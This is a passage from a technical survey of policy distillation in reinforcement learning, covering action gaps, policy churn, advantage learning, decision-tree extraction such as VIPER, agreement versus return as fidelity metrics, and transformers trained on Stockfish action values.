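| 0.1 | 0.505 | 0.55 | 0.88 |
| 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 1.00 |
| 0.001 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When two actions differ in value by 0.02 and the temperature is 1, a student that gives each a probability of one half has a KL divergence of only 0.00005, so training does little to separate them. Lowering the temperature to 0.01 raises that divergence to 0.33. At a temperature of 0.001, the target puts nearly all its probability on the better action, and even a gap of 0.002 produces a strong preference.

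People who distil classifiers usually raise the temperature, because a classifier's probabilities are often close to 0 or 1 and a higher temperature exposes the differences among the less likely answers. Action values need a lower temperature instead. A suitable temperature also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 100 would make a temperature of 1 have the same effect as 0.01 did before.

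Rusu and colleagues compare their loss to the one Farahmand and colleagues used, which weights each disagreement by the action gap. The two losses behave much alike when gaps are well below the temperature. In that range, if the student rates two actions equally, the loss pushes it toward the better one with a strength proportional to the gap. At larger gaps the push levels off. With a temperature of 0.01, gaps of 0.2 and 20 produce practically the same target, although choosing the wrong action loses a hundred times as much value when the gap is 20.

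A student trained this way is also not a surrogate for the teacher's values. It matches the teacher perfectly when Q̂(a) = Q(a)/T + c, where c is any constant. At a temperature of 0.01, its outputs then differ by 2 where the teacher's differ by 0.02, and their overall level is arbitrary. The student can choose moves, but an overseer can't use its outputs to tell whether the agent is in a good position.

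### What the scores leave open

Rusu and colleagues measured game scores but did not count how often each student chose a different action from its teacher. The Breakout result fits their explanation, but they did not show that the weak student's mistakes occurred in near ties. Counting disagreements by the size of the action gap would have tested this directly.

In Q*bert, the loss that produced the best player may not have produced the most faithful copy. A perfect copy would score about as much as its teacher, but one student scored 55 percent more, so it must have played differently in ways that affected its score.

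The comparison may also favour KL divergence somewhat. The experimenters chose the temperature using the same four games, and squared error has no equivalent setting to tune. They give no margin of error for these scores, so the small differences in Freeway and Pong may be noise. The large difference in Breakout is less likely to be noise, but it comes from only one game.

In another comparison of KL divergence and the best-action loss, a single network learned to play Freeway, Pong and Q*bert together. It averaged 117 percent of its teachers' scores when trained with KL divergence and 105 percent when trained with the best-action loss. This supports the ranking, though all three games were also in the original comparison.

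An average over games can hide a poor score in one of them. Rusu and colleagues used KL divergence to train students on ten games. Students with 7 percent of the teacher's parameters averaged 101.7 percent of its score, but in Space Invaders they reached only 49.4 percent. Students with 4 percent of the parameters averaged 83.9 percent and reached 20.9 percent in Space Invaders.

Ten years later, Khosravi, Demirel and colleagues (2025) used the same loss in *Practical Policy Distillation for Reinforcement Learning in Radio Access Networks* to fit a controller into the limited hardware of mobile-phone base stations. For each packet of data, the controller chooses one of 28 combinations of signal modulation and error-correcting code. They repeat the advice to use a low temperature but do not state which temperature they used.

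Their teacher had about 105,000 parameters and their smallest student about 3,500. In three simulated test scenarios, students of a single teacher kept data throughput within 0.6 percent of the teacher's. A network of the smallest size that learned by trial and error, without a teacher, fell short by 10 to 25 percent. The smallest student differed more on other measures than on throughput, with a reward about 2 percent lower and a transmission error rate up to 6.5 percent higher in relative terms.

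Khosravi and colleagues also found that the teacher and students chose the 28 settings with almost the same overall frequencies. This is weaker evidence than agreement, because two models with the same frequencies can still choose different settings in the same state.

### A teacher that keeps changing its choices

If small action gaps make the greedy action easy to change, an agent's choices should be unstable while it learns. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measured this by comparing an Atari agent's network with a copy from one update earlier. A single update on just 32 recorded moves changed the greedy action in about 10 percent of states.

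Few practitioners expected this. Schaul and colleagues asked more than 50 of them how many updates it would take to change the greedy action in 10 percent of states, and the median answer was 1,000. At the measured rate, over ten million updates, an agent's greedy action changes about a million times in the average state. In Pong, the rate was still about 5 percent per update late in training, when the agent's play was arguably optimal.

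In a two-armed bandit, a problem with one state and two actions, the greedy action can keep changing even when nothing is random. Say the true values are 10.00 for action A and 9.98 for action B, and both estimates start at zero. Updates alternate between the actions, starting with B, and each update moves that action's estimate a tenth of the way to its true value.

| Update | Estimate of A | Estimate of B | Greedy action |
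|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.998 | B |
| 2 | 1.000 | 0.998 | A |
| 3 | 1.000 | 1.896 | B |
| 4 | 1.900 | 1.896 | A |

For 76 updates, whichever estimate has just moved is the higher one. The alternation ends when both estimates are above 9.8 and the steps are too small to reverse their order. It happens because the estimates have to rise much further than the 0.02 between them, and it lasts longer with smaller steps.

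In the bandit, each update affects only one estimate, but an update to a neural network can shift the values of every action in every state, including states that were not in the training batch. Schaul and colleagues found that churn remained high when they fixed the training data, and also when they trained on observed returns instead of the network's own estimates. It dropped sharply when they replaced the deep network with a linear model. They conclude that the most likely cause is noisy updates combined with a network whose outputs all depend on shared parameters.

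Most changes were between actions with different effects, but many did little damage to the score because different policies can be equally good. For example, a player can often reach the same place by going up and then left, or left and then up. In Catch, a toy game in which a paddle must meet a falling ball, the experimenters could calculate the true action gaps. Late in training, the changes were concentrated in states where the gap was zero and became increasingly rare in states where the choice mattered.

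Because of churn, a student that agrees with a saved teacher in 95 percent of states may match it about as closely as the teacher itself did one update later. Churn also supports Rusu and colleagues' worry about training only on the teacher's best action, since that action would have been different in some states if the teacher's training had stopped one update earlier.

Some churn is useful during training because it makes the agent try different actions. Schaul and colleagues removed the random actions that agents normally use for exploration, and performance often held up. When they also removed most of the churn from the agent's behaviour, performance collapsed in most games.

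Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, argue that uncontrolled churn also does harm. When an update accidentally changes the values in other states, it changes the greedy actions there. Those values and actions then help to determine the next training targets, so the errors can build up. Their remedy is to add a penalty to the training loss. For a second batch of states and actions that the main update does not use, the penalty on the values is the average of

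(Qₜ(s,a) − Qₜ₋₁(s,a))²,

where Qₜ is the current network and Qₜ₋₁ is the network from one update earlier. This reduced both the drift in values and the number of changed greedy actions in a set of simplified Atari games, and the agents learned faster and scored higher. A similar penalty on policies improved most results in simulated robot control.

The two findings are compatible. Schaul and colleagues let agents act with a copy of the network refreshed only about once every 1,000 updates, and most of churn's benefit for exploration remained. Ordinary training therefore seems to produce much more churn than exploration needs.

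### Widening the gaps on purpose

Another approach is to make the gaps larger. Advantage learning, which Leemon Baird proposed in the 1990s and Bellemare and colleagues adapted, lowers the values of actions that look worse than the best one. In each sweep of value iteration, the new estimate becomes

usual new estimate − α[V(s) − Q(s,a)],

where V(s) is the highest current action value in the state and α is between 0 and 1. The bracket is zero for the action that currently looks best, so its estimate is unaffected. Every other action loses a fraction α of its current distance from the best.

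When the state values have settled, the usual estimate has the true gap g. If G is the final gap under advantage learning, then G = g + αG, so

G = g/(1 − α).

With α = 0.9, every gap becomes ten times as large. The values 10.00 and 9.98 become 10.00 and 9.80, so under the half-gap rule the choice can withstand errors of up to 0.1 instead of 0.01. Advantage learning makes the choice more robust this way, but the estimate for the worse action is now wrong by 0.18 as a prediction of future reward.

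Advantage learning can help only if it widens the gaps during training and the network's errors grow less than the gaps do. Multiplying a finished network's advantages by ten would also widen every gap, but it would multiply the errors by ten and leave every choice unchanged.

Bellemare and colleagues tested advantage learning and a variant that favours repeating the same action on 60 Atari games, changing only the learning rule of a DQN. In one set of experiments, the emulator randomly ignored a quarter of the agent's inputs and repeated the previous action. Advantage learning scored significantly better than the ordinary rule in 37 games and worse in one, while the variant was better in 35 and worse in one. In a separate set with the original DQN settings and twice as much training, the median improvement in score was 8.4 percent for advantage learning and 9.1 percent for the variant. The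 mean improvements were 27.0 and 32.5 percent, so a minority of games accounted for much of the gain.

Larger gaps may not be the only reason. In an episode of Space Invaders, the new rules also produced lower and more realistic state values. Ordinary Q-learning tends to overestimate values because it takes the maximum of noisy estimates, and Bellemare and colleagues suggest that larger gaps reduce this bias. In experiments by Schaul and colleagues, advantage learning substantially reduced churn, which is more direct evidence of an effect on choices.

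### When a wider gap slows learning

Advantage learning lowers the estimated values of actions that currently look worse, which early in training may include the best action. Zhang, Gan and Tan (2022), in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning*, show the effect on a chain of 11 states. States on the right half of the chain each give a reward of 1. States on the left half give −1, except the last, which gives 3. The best policy is to go left from every state, but the early estimates favour going right because the rewards there are closer. Advantage learning then lowers the estimated value of going left even further.

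They compared it with ordinary value iteration and with their own clipped version, which widens a gap only when the worse action's value is already close to the best action's.

| Method | Average action gap | Sweeps until the policy was optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary value iteration | 1.65 | 78 |
| Advantage learning | 163.33 | 138 |
| Clipped advantage learning | 15.71 | 113 |

Advantage learning made the average gap about a hundred times as large but took 77 percent more sweeps to find the best policy. The calculations were exact, so the example shows the slowdown from wide gaps but not their benefit, which is protection against noise.

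Zhang and colleagues also trained neural networks on six small games, where estimation errors do occur. Advantage learning improved on a DQN by 20 percent on average, and the clipped version improved on it by 46 percent. Without clipping, advantage learning did slightly worse than the DQN in two of the games. Widening every action gap as much as possible is therefore a poor goal, even though some widening helps.

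### Uneven gaps

van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, question whether small gaps are the real problem. They studied a chain of 50 states with rewards only at the ends, where going left is always best. Their agent used a linear model in which neighbouring states share parameters. The model could represent the true values exactly, yet below a certain discount factor the agent failed to learn the best policy. An agent with a separate estimate for every state had no such trouble.

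A low discount factor makes the action gaps small, so small gaps seemed a likely cause. Van Seijen and colleagues tested this by multiplying the rewards by 100, which made every gap 100 times as large. The results did not change significantly. They then added 100 to every action value, which made the gaps much smaller relative to the values, and again saw no significant change.

The test with larger rewards rules out the absolute size of the gap as the cause, but not its size relative to the error. In a linear model whose estimates start at zero, multiplying the rewards by 100 also multiplies every estimate and every error by 100, so the greedy actions stay the same. The test with raised values is more informative because it changed the relative gaps without simply rescaling the whole problem.

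Their alternative hypothesis is that learning suffers when gaps differ greatly in size from state to state. Consider a long corridor with a single reward of 1 at the left end and no randomness. In a state n steps from the reward, going left is worth γ^(n−1) and going right is worth γ^(n+1), so the gap is

γ^(n−1) · (1 − γ²).

At a discount factor of 0.99, the action gap one step from the reward is 1.6 times as large as the gap 50 steps away. At 0.9 it is 175 times as large, and at 0.5 it is more than 500 trillion times as large.

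To measure this unevenness, van Seijen and colleagues compute the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithms of all positive gaps. Multiplying all the gaps by 100 does not change this measure, which fits the result of their first test.

They suggest that squared error may be part of the problem. Training on it may produce errors of similar size across the states, but choosing the right action requires tiny errors only where the action gaps are tiny. A model with shared parameters would then use much of its capacity on unnecessary precision in the other states. They say this explanation needs further experiments.

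If this is right, distillation with a single temperature could have a similar weakness. At a temperature of 0.01, a gap of 0.0001 gives the better action a probability of 0.5025, barely above chance. Lowering the temperature enough to turn that gap into a clear preference would make the preference near-certain for slightly larger gaps, including those that are just noise in the teacher.

The remedy van Seijen and colleagues tested is to learn a logarithm of the values. For rewards that are never negative, they use the mapping

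f(x) = c · ln(x + γᵏ) + d,

where c and d set the scale and starting point, and k sets the smallest value that the model can still represent accurately. In the corridor, as long as the values are well above γᵏ, the gap after the mapping is

c · [ln γ^(n−1) − ln γ^(n+1)] = −2c · ln γ,

which no longer depends on n. With c = 1 and a discount factor of 0.5, it is about 1.39 in every state. The mapping keeps the order of the actions, so the best action remains the best.

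Random outcomes complicate the method because the average of logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. The learning rule therefore does part of its averaging before the mapping. To handle negative rewards, the agent learns separate values for gains and losses and subtracts one from the other when it chooses an action.

The mapping solved the problem in the 50-state chain at low discount factors. Van Seijen and colleagues then added it to a DQN and tested it on 55 Atari games. The modified agent performed strongly at a discount factor of 0.96, whereas the ordinary DQN did best at 0.99. It did less well at much lower discount factors, and they suspect that other effects contributed to the Atari result. The evidence that uneven gaps cause trouble is therefore strongest in the chain, where they could calculate the gaps and check whether every action was correct.

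## Decision trees that imitate a policy: agreement against cost

A decision tree picks an action through a series of simple tests. In the mountain car problem, the first test might be whether the car is moving right, the next whether it is past a certain point on the slope, and so on down to a leaf that holds an action. A small tree fits on a page, whereas the Atari students were neural networks, which are hard to read even when small.

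Researchers may copy a neural policy into a tree to read it or to prove things about it, such as that a controller never lets a pole fall. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) calculated how far the numbers describing a moment in the game of Pong could shift before the controller changed its action. This took less than 3 seconds per state for a tree. For a neural network, a specialised tool took between 12 and 649 seconds in four states and timed out after an hour in the fifth.

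Most decision trees that imitate a policy output only an action, so they have no value error to measure. The natural replacement is agreement, meaning how often the tree chooses the same action as the policy. But agreement counts every mistake equally and depends on which states are tested.

### Agreement in three control tasks

Dahlin and colleagues tested both kinds of metric on decision trees trained to copy deep Q-networks. They used hard trees, which test one input at a time, and soft trees, in which each node weighs all the inputs to compute the probability of taking the right-hand branch.

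For the mountain car, they measured agreement at 10,000 points on a grid of positions and velocities. To measure value error, they ran the tree and the teacher from 400 points on a coarser grid and compared the returns each obtained, not predicted values.

Dahlin and colleagues conclude that agreement predicted performance better than the error between the returns did. The error barely changed with tree depth, and for hard trees it even rose slightly. Agreement rose steadily with depth for hard trees, and those of depth 7 or more matched or slightly beat the teacher. Among soft trees, agreement peaked at depth 5, and the depth-5 tree was the only one whose confidence interval overlapped with the teacher's.

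This may be partly because the error also rises when a tree outperforms its teacher. The grid also included starting points high on the slope or at full speed, whereas the performance test always began with the car at rest near the valley floor.

In CarRacing, the controller must drive a car around a lap using only images of the track. For this task, Dahlin and colleagues also trained kernel machines, which choose an action by comparing the current image with stored examples. Kernel machines that agreed with the teacher up to about 60 percent of the time were unusable as drivers. Those with a higher penalty for training errors agreed with the teacher on every test image and drove as well as it did.

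This shows that 60 percent agreement was too low, but not how much is enough, because no kernel machines scored in between. The perfect scores may also be inflated. The test images were a random tenth of the frames from a few laps driven by the teacher, and the car always started from the same place, so most test images probably had near-duplicates in the training set.

In CartPole, a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. Neither metric correlated well with performance. Hard trees had almost the same agreement at every depth, and nearly all reached the maximum score, including one with only three tests. For soft trees, performance had no clear relation to either metric.

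Dahlin and colleagues suggest that the test covered the wrong states. Every episode starts with the cart near the centre and the pole nearly upright, and a good controller keeps them there. But the test grid extended to the edges of the track and to angles at which the pole has almost fallen. Many of these points rarely occur in runs, so mistakes there have little effect on the score.

### Small errors in air traffic control

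*XDQN* (Kontogiannis and Vouros, 2023) uses a surrogate that does predict action values. The agents represent flights on three busy days in Spanish airspace. Each agent chooses among 11 ground delays, from 0 to 10, to avoid overcrowding the sectors along its route. The surrogate adds up the outputs of many boosted regression trees and learns to match a deep Q-network's values by minimising squared error.

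The mean absolute error ranged from 0.24 to 2.12, depending on the day and the action. Kontogiannis and Vouros call this relatively small because the action values were around 200 in size. Yet the surrogate and the network chose different actions in 9 to 18 percent of cases.

| Day in 2019 | Mean absolute error, averaged over the 11 actions | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 July | 1.07 | 88.5% |
| 8 July | 1.19 | 81.9% |
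| 14 July | 1.18 | 90.9% |

The errors on 8 and 14 July were almost identical, but agreement differed by nine percentage points. Kontogiannis and Vouros do not report the action gaps, though the half-gap rule means that at least one value was off by half the gap or more wherever the two models disagreed.

It isn't clear whether the disagreements did any harm. The surrogate also supplied targets for training the network, and the published performance scores are for the network trained this way, not for the surrogate acting alone.

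### Learning from the student's own states

A tree that agrees with its teacher in 99 percent of the teacher's states will make its first mistake after about 100 steps on average. It may then reach states unlike any it was trained or tested on.

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is an imitation-learning algorithm that addresses this problem. It runs the student, records the states the student reaches, and labels each with the action the teacher would take. It then retrains the student on all the data collected so far and repeats.

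In its usual form, DAgger treats every disagreement as equally bad. Bastani and colleagues point out that this wastes information, because many teachers also supply the value of each action. Their algorithm, VIPER, uses those values to decide which states the tree should learn best:

1. Run the teacher for several episodes and record each state with the teacher's action.
2. Give each recorded state the weight w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s,a), the teacher's value for the state minus the value of its worst action.
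3. Draw a new training set from the recorded states, with probabilities proportional to the weights.
4. Train a tree on this set with a standard tree-learning algorithm.
5. Run the tree, label the states it reaches with the teacher's actions, add them to the record and return to step 2.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER returns the best tree it has produced. For Pong, Bastani and colleagues used 80 rounds of ten episodes each.

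The weights approximate a more exact measure of cost. If the student takes action â in state s, the loss is

ℓ(s) = V(s) − Q(s,â),

where V and Q are the teacher's values. This is the regret of a single decision, with the teacher in place of the best policy. Bastani and colleagues prove that, as in the chain walk, these losses add up over the states the student visits to exactly the difference between the teacher's expected return and the student's.

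The result requires the teacher's true values and an average over the states the student visits, but it doesn't assume that gaps are small. Individual losses can be negative, because a student can improve on a teacher that isn't optimal.

### Critical states

Bastani and colleagues call a state critical if taking the wrong action there loses all later reward. In CartPole, pushing the wrong way when the pole is about to fall ends the episode, while the same push is easy to correct when the pole is upright.

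Critical states weaken the guarantee for ordinary DAgger. Ignoring smaller terms, its bound on the lost return is u × T × ε, where T is the number of steps, ε is the rate of disagreement during training and u is the most that a single wrong action can lose. In an episode of 200 steps with a reward of 1 per step and 1 percent disagreement, u can be close to 200, so the bound can be about 400, which is more than the total reward available.

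With cost weights, the bound is T times the average weighted disagreement. For the same 1 percent disagreement rate, the bound is 2 if all the mistakes occur where the weight is 1, and 400 again if they all occur where the weight is 200.

The guarantee applies to students with a convex training loss, which decision trees don't have. VIPER uses the same procedure on trees as a heuristic, so the evidence that it works has to come from experiments.

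### A policy that agrees more and earns less

In Theorem 2.3, Bastani and colleagues construct a problem in which the policy with fewer disagreements is much worse. For example, suppose an agent has 30 steps and starts at position 0 in a corridor that runs from −9 to 9. It can move left, right or down. Moving down from −8 leads to a reward of 30, while −9 is a dead end with no reward. Reaching 9 gives a reward of 29.5. Any move that isn't available ends the episode without further reward.

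The teacher goes left to −8 and then down, which earns 30. Suppose the student is so simple that it can only go left everywhere or right everywhere.

The student that always goes left matches the teacher until it reaches −8, where it misses the prize and walks into the dead end. It disagrees with the teacher in one of its ten decisions and earns nothing. The student that always goes right disagrees in nine of its ten and earns 29.5.

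The teacher's values explain the difference. In positions 0 to 7, a step to the right loses nothing, because the teacher could still turn round and reach the prize in time. The step from 8 to 9 loses 0.5, while the single mistake at −8 loses 30.

| Measure | Always left | Always right |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | 0 | 29.5 |
| Disagreements in ten decisions | 1 | 9 |
| Value lost through the disagreements | 30 | 0.5 |
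| Sum of VIPER's weights over the disagreements | 30 | 270 |

A plain count of disagreements ranks the worse policy first, and the exact loss ranks the better one first. But the theorem applies to the exact loss, not to the weights VIPER trains with. In positions 0 to 8, moving down ends the episode with no reward, so the worst action is worth 0 and the weight is 30. Each of the student's nine disagreements therefore adds 30 to the weighted loss, and VIPER's weights rank the worse policy first, as the plain count does.

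### The worst action or the second best

*MAVIPER* (Milani, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), which extends VIPER to teams of agents, explains the weight as a measure of how much worse off an agent would be if it took the worst possible action. The weight equals the action gap when there are only two actions, because the worst is also the second best, but it can be very different from the gap when there are three or more.

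Suppose one state offers actions worth 10, 9.99 and 0, and another offers actions worth 10, 8 and 8. The action gaps are 0.01 and 2, but VIPER's weights are 10 and 2. The first state therefore appears five times as often in the training set, even though choosing its second-best action instead of its best would lose only 0.01.

The weights are least useful when every state has one disastrous action. On a motorway, a driver could swerve into the barrier at any moment, so every moment gets a high weight, even when the real choice is between two equally good lanes.

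Using the second-best action instead would cause the opposite problem. The first state would have a weight of only 0.01, even though a tree that chose the action worth 0 there would lose 10. VIPER has to set the weight before the tree's choice is known, and the worst action is the safe assumption because no mistake can lose more. Farahmand and colleagues avoid the problem with a loss that penalizes each wrong action by the value it actually loses, but this requires a learning algorithm that can handle a separate penalty for every action.

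When a teacher outputs only probabilities, Bastani and colleagues use the logarithm of each action's probability as its value. A state then has a high weight if the teacher gives some action a very low probability, so the weight reflects the teacher's confidence and not necessarily how much reward depends on the choice.

### Smaller trees, and what they leave out

Despite these weaknesses, VIPER's weights made a large difference in Pong compared with DAgger, which counted disagreements without weighting them. The table shows the size of the smallest tree that reached a given score, where 21 is a perfect game and 0 is a draw.

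| Score | Nodes with VIPER | Nodes with DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

Bastani and colleagues think this is probably because VIPER prioritizes critical states. While the ball is far away, all three actions have similar values, so even the worst-action weight is low and the tree can ignore the details. Measuring the smaller tree's robustness also took less time, at under 3 seconds per state compared with 36 to 40 seconds for DAgger's tree.

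The comparison covers a single game described by a handful of numbers. In a simulated running task, VIPER's tree earned 4,014 against the network's 4,189, but had 9,757 nodes, too many to read. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that the later method MoËT outperformed VIPER in both fidelity and reward.

Vos and Verwer (2023), in *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes*, tested trees with at most eight leaves, small enough to understand at a glance. They compared VIPER with a method that searches directly for the tree with the highest return, without using the teacher. Scores were scaled so that random play gets 0 and the best possible policy gets 1. On a 12-by-12 frozen lake, where the agent must cross slippery ice without falling into holes, VIPER's tree scored 0.19 and the direct search's tree scored 0.68.

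VIPER used some of the student tree's few leaves to copy the teacher's moves on the right side of the lake. The teacher often went there, but the student never did, and the student kept falling into holes on the left. Collecting data from the student does not fully prevent this mismatch, because VIPER's training set also keeps the states from the teacher's first runs and from all earlier trees.

Given two hours, the direct search did at least as well as VIPER in 11 of 13 problems. However, it needs a complete model of the problem, and it performed poorly on larger problems. In tic-tac-toe, the direct search scored 0.43 and VIPER scored 0.80.

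### Which metrics recent work reports

Researchers still report agreement, but many now treat how well the tree performs the task as the main test. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) distils a balancing controller into a tree of depth 7. It monitors how closely the tree's torque matches the teacher's, but its primary metric is whether the tree can keep the system balanced for 1,000 steps in each of 50 consecutive episodes. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) compares returns and finds that most trees perform about as well as their teachers. In a simulated moon landing, the tree did much better than its teacher, possibly because the teacher had overfitted.

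*Critic-Driven Voronoi-Quantization for Distilling Deep RL Policies to Explainable Models* (2026) also uses the mean return. Its method divides the states into regions, each with a simple linear policy, and uses the teacher's value estimates to decide where to add regions. In the moon-landing task, the method needed about 60 linear policies, while placing regions at random took about three times as many for similar results.

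Exact agreement is of little use when actions are continuous, because two controllers will almost never choose the same force. In *ORCAID*, Lopez-Miguel, Eiter and colleagues (2026) therefore report the mean squared error between the student's and teacher's actions, the ratio of the student's return to the teacher's, and the size of the model. Across nine control tasks, a lower error did not always mean a higher return. They attribute this to small deviations that compound over time and lead to different trajectories. Squared error has the same flaw as agreement, since it doesn't depend on how much a deviation lowers the return.

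Games in which good players randomise need another approach. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (2026) scores trees by the distance between their action probabilities and the teacher's, and by the gap in expected value. Rock-paper-scissors shows why both are useful. Against an opponent who plays all three moves equally often, a student that always plays rock loses nothing in expected value. But its probabilities are far from the teacher's, and a different opponent could exploit them.

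Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) report the clearest recent case of agreement failing to predict performance in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*. Their teacher policy relieves overloaded lines in a simulated power grid by choosing among 219 switching actions. They trained a tree with 100 leaves and a random forest of 100 much larger trees to imitate it, using states in which at least one line was above 85 percent of its limit.

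| Controller | Agreement with teacher | Mean reward | Episodes survived to three weeks, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | – | 4,530 | 37 |
| Tree | 78.3% | 5,584 | 59 |
| Forest | 63.3% | 5,581 | 59 |

The tree agreed with the teacher far more often than the forest did, but the two earned almost identical rewards, both higher than the teacher's. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that the teacher, which had not finished learning, sometimes picked poor actions at random, while the students always chose the same action in a given state. Training on stressed states may also have helped by focusing the students on decisions that matter.

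The mean reward can also fail to reflect an overload. In one episode that the tree completed, its actions briefly pushed a line above 120 percent of the line's limit.

### Reading and proving things about the teacher

A tree can be a good controller but explain its teacher poorly. Dmitruka and Freivalds measured how much the teacher and the tree relied on each group of inputs. The teacher relied mostly on how heavily the lines were loaded, whereas the tree relied mostly on how the grid was connected. Someone who read the tree to learn why the teacher acts as it does could be misled even in states where the two agree.

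*Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* (2025) notes the argument that a deep tree can be harder to read than a compact neural network. It measures a policy's interpretability by the time and memory needed to run it. These are easy to compare but only a rough guide to how well a person can follow the policy.

Proofs are most useful when the tree itself will be in control. Bastani and colleagues extracted a 31-node tree for a simplified Pong, and it played perfectly in 50 test games. A solver then found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle swung back and forth and could miss the ball. The original network did not have this fault. After Bastani and colleagues added one test to the tree, the solver proved that the tree would never lose.

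If the network stays in control, a proof about the tree has to carry over to the network. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried this with simulated drones that search for targets on a grid. Their trees agreed with the networks 97.9 percent of the time. They first used agreement alone to bound the network's collision risk. If the tree and network disagree in a share ε of steps, the chance of at least one disagreement in H steps is at most H × ε, so the network's collision risk exceeds the tree's by at most that much.

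With 200 steps and 2.1 percent disagreement, the bound H × ε is 4.2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the bound is useless here. For it to limit the extra risk to one percentage point, the tree would have to agree with the policy on 99.995 percent of steps.

Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated 10,000 episodes with the original networks. The collision risk was 0.2 percent, close to the 0.3 percent calculated for the trees. The chance of capturing every target differed more, at 48.2 percent for the networks and 43.8 percent for the trees. The location of the disagreements helps explain why they affected captures more than collisions. Only 7 percent occurred within two cells of another drone, where a wrong move could cause a crash, while 68 percent occurred in areas with at least three other drones in communication range.

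The evidence that the networks are safe thus comes mainly from the simulation, which would have given the same collision estimate without the trees. That estimate applies only to drones that start at random positions. Farooq and Iqbal warn that clustered or adversarial starts could produce different risks, and recommend monitoring the drones during flight.

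## Chess networks trained to copy Stockfish

A chess engine can assign a value to every legal move in a position, so researchers can compare a surrogate's accuracy in matching those values with its playing strength. Stockfish, which many consider the strongest engine, chooses its moves by searching a vast number of possible continuations. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how much of Stockfish's playing strength a neural network could learn to reproduce without searching.

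The ChessBench dataset contains 15.3 billion action values calculated by Stockfish 16. They cover every legal move in about 530 million different positions, taken from 10 million games on the chess site Lichess. Stockfish evaluated each move for 50 milliseconds, so a single process would have needed 24 years to calculate them all.

Stockfish measures an advantage in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted these scores to win percentages with a formula from Lichess:

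win percentage = 100 / (1 + exp(−0.00368208 × centipawns)).

An advantage of one pawn becomes 59 percent, and one of three pawns becomes 75 percent. There is no discount factor, so a win is worth the same however long it takes.

The students were transformers, the type of network behind most language models. The table compares them with the version of Stockfish that produced the labels. Ratings use the Elo scale, on which a player rated 200 above an opponent can expect to score about 76 percent of the game points. A network solves a puzzle only if it finds every move of the solution.

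| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 9 million parameters | 2,025 | 88.9% |
| Transformer, 136 million parameters | 2,259 | 94.5% |
| Transformer, 270 million parameters | 2,299 | 95.4% |
| Stockfish, 50 milliseconds per legal move | 2,711 | 99.8% |

The largest network earned a grandmaster-level rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on Lichess, but only 2,299 against other programs on the site.

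### Three ways to choose a move

Ruoss and colleagues compared three kinds of training target. An action-value network takes a position and a move and predicts the win percentage after that move. To play, it evaluates every legal move and picks the one with the highest prediction.

A state-value network receives only a position. It evaluates, from the opponent's side, the position after each legal move and picks the move that leaves the opponent worst off.

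A best-move network learns only which move Stockfish ranked highest. It outputs a probability for each of the 1,968 moves the notation allows, and the player chooses the most probable legal move.

The comparison used networks with 9 million parameters and positions from one million games. The relative ratings come from matches between the three networks, with the best-move network's rating set to zero.

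| Training target | Move agreement | Puzzles solved | Kendall's tau | Relative rating, same games | Relative rating, same number of examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action values | 63.0% | 83.3% | 0.259 | +492 | +252 |
| State values | 58.5% | 77.5% | 0.215 | +257 | +264 |
| Best move | 56.7% | 65.7% | 0.116 | 0 | 0 |

The action-value network's original lead seems to have come mainly from the amount of data. A position has about 30 legal moves, so the same games supply about 30 times as many action values as state values. When Ruoss and colleagues trained all three networks again on 40 million examples each, the state-value network did slightly better than the action-value network on agreement and puzzles, and their ratings were equal within the margin of error. The action-value network stayed ahead only on Kendall's tau.

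When trained on data from the same games, the best-move network agreed with Stockfish almost as often as the state-value network did, but its rating was 257 points lower. With that gap, the state-value network would score about 81 percent of the points in games between the two. The best-move network also solved 12 percentage points fewer puzzles. Puzzles usually have only one good move, so this suggests that it makes serious mistakes more often.

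Ruoss and colleagues think this is because a best-move label leaves out everything Stockfish calculated about the other moves, just as the best-action loss discarded most of the Atari teachers' values. They suspect that training on Stockfish's preferences over all moves would close most of the gap, but did not test this.

Kendall's tau was low even for the best network, probably because most legal moves are bad and their order counts as much as the order of the good ones.

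### Classification instead of squared error

The value networks divide the range of win percentages from 0 to 100 into 128 equal bins, each 0.78 percentage points wide, and output a probability for each bin. The predicted win percentage is the average of the bin centres, weighted by these probabilities.

The simplest training label gives a probability of 1 to the bin that contains Stockfish's value and 0 to the rest. This treats a prediction in the next bin as no better than one at the other end of the scale. HL-Gauss, which Ehsan Imani and Martha White proposed in 2018, spreads the label over neighbouring bins. It centres a normal curve on the target value, and each bin's label cᵢ is the area under the curve within that bin. The loss is

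−Σᵢ cᵢ log hᵢ,

where hᵢ is the probability the network gives to bin i. Farebrother, Orbay and colleagues (2024), in *Stop Regressing*, recommend a standard deviation of 0.75 bin widths, and Ruoss and colleagues followed this advice. A value in the middle of a bin then gives that bin a label of about 0.50, the bins on either side 0.23 each, and the next two 0.02 each.

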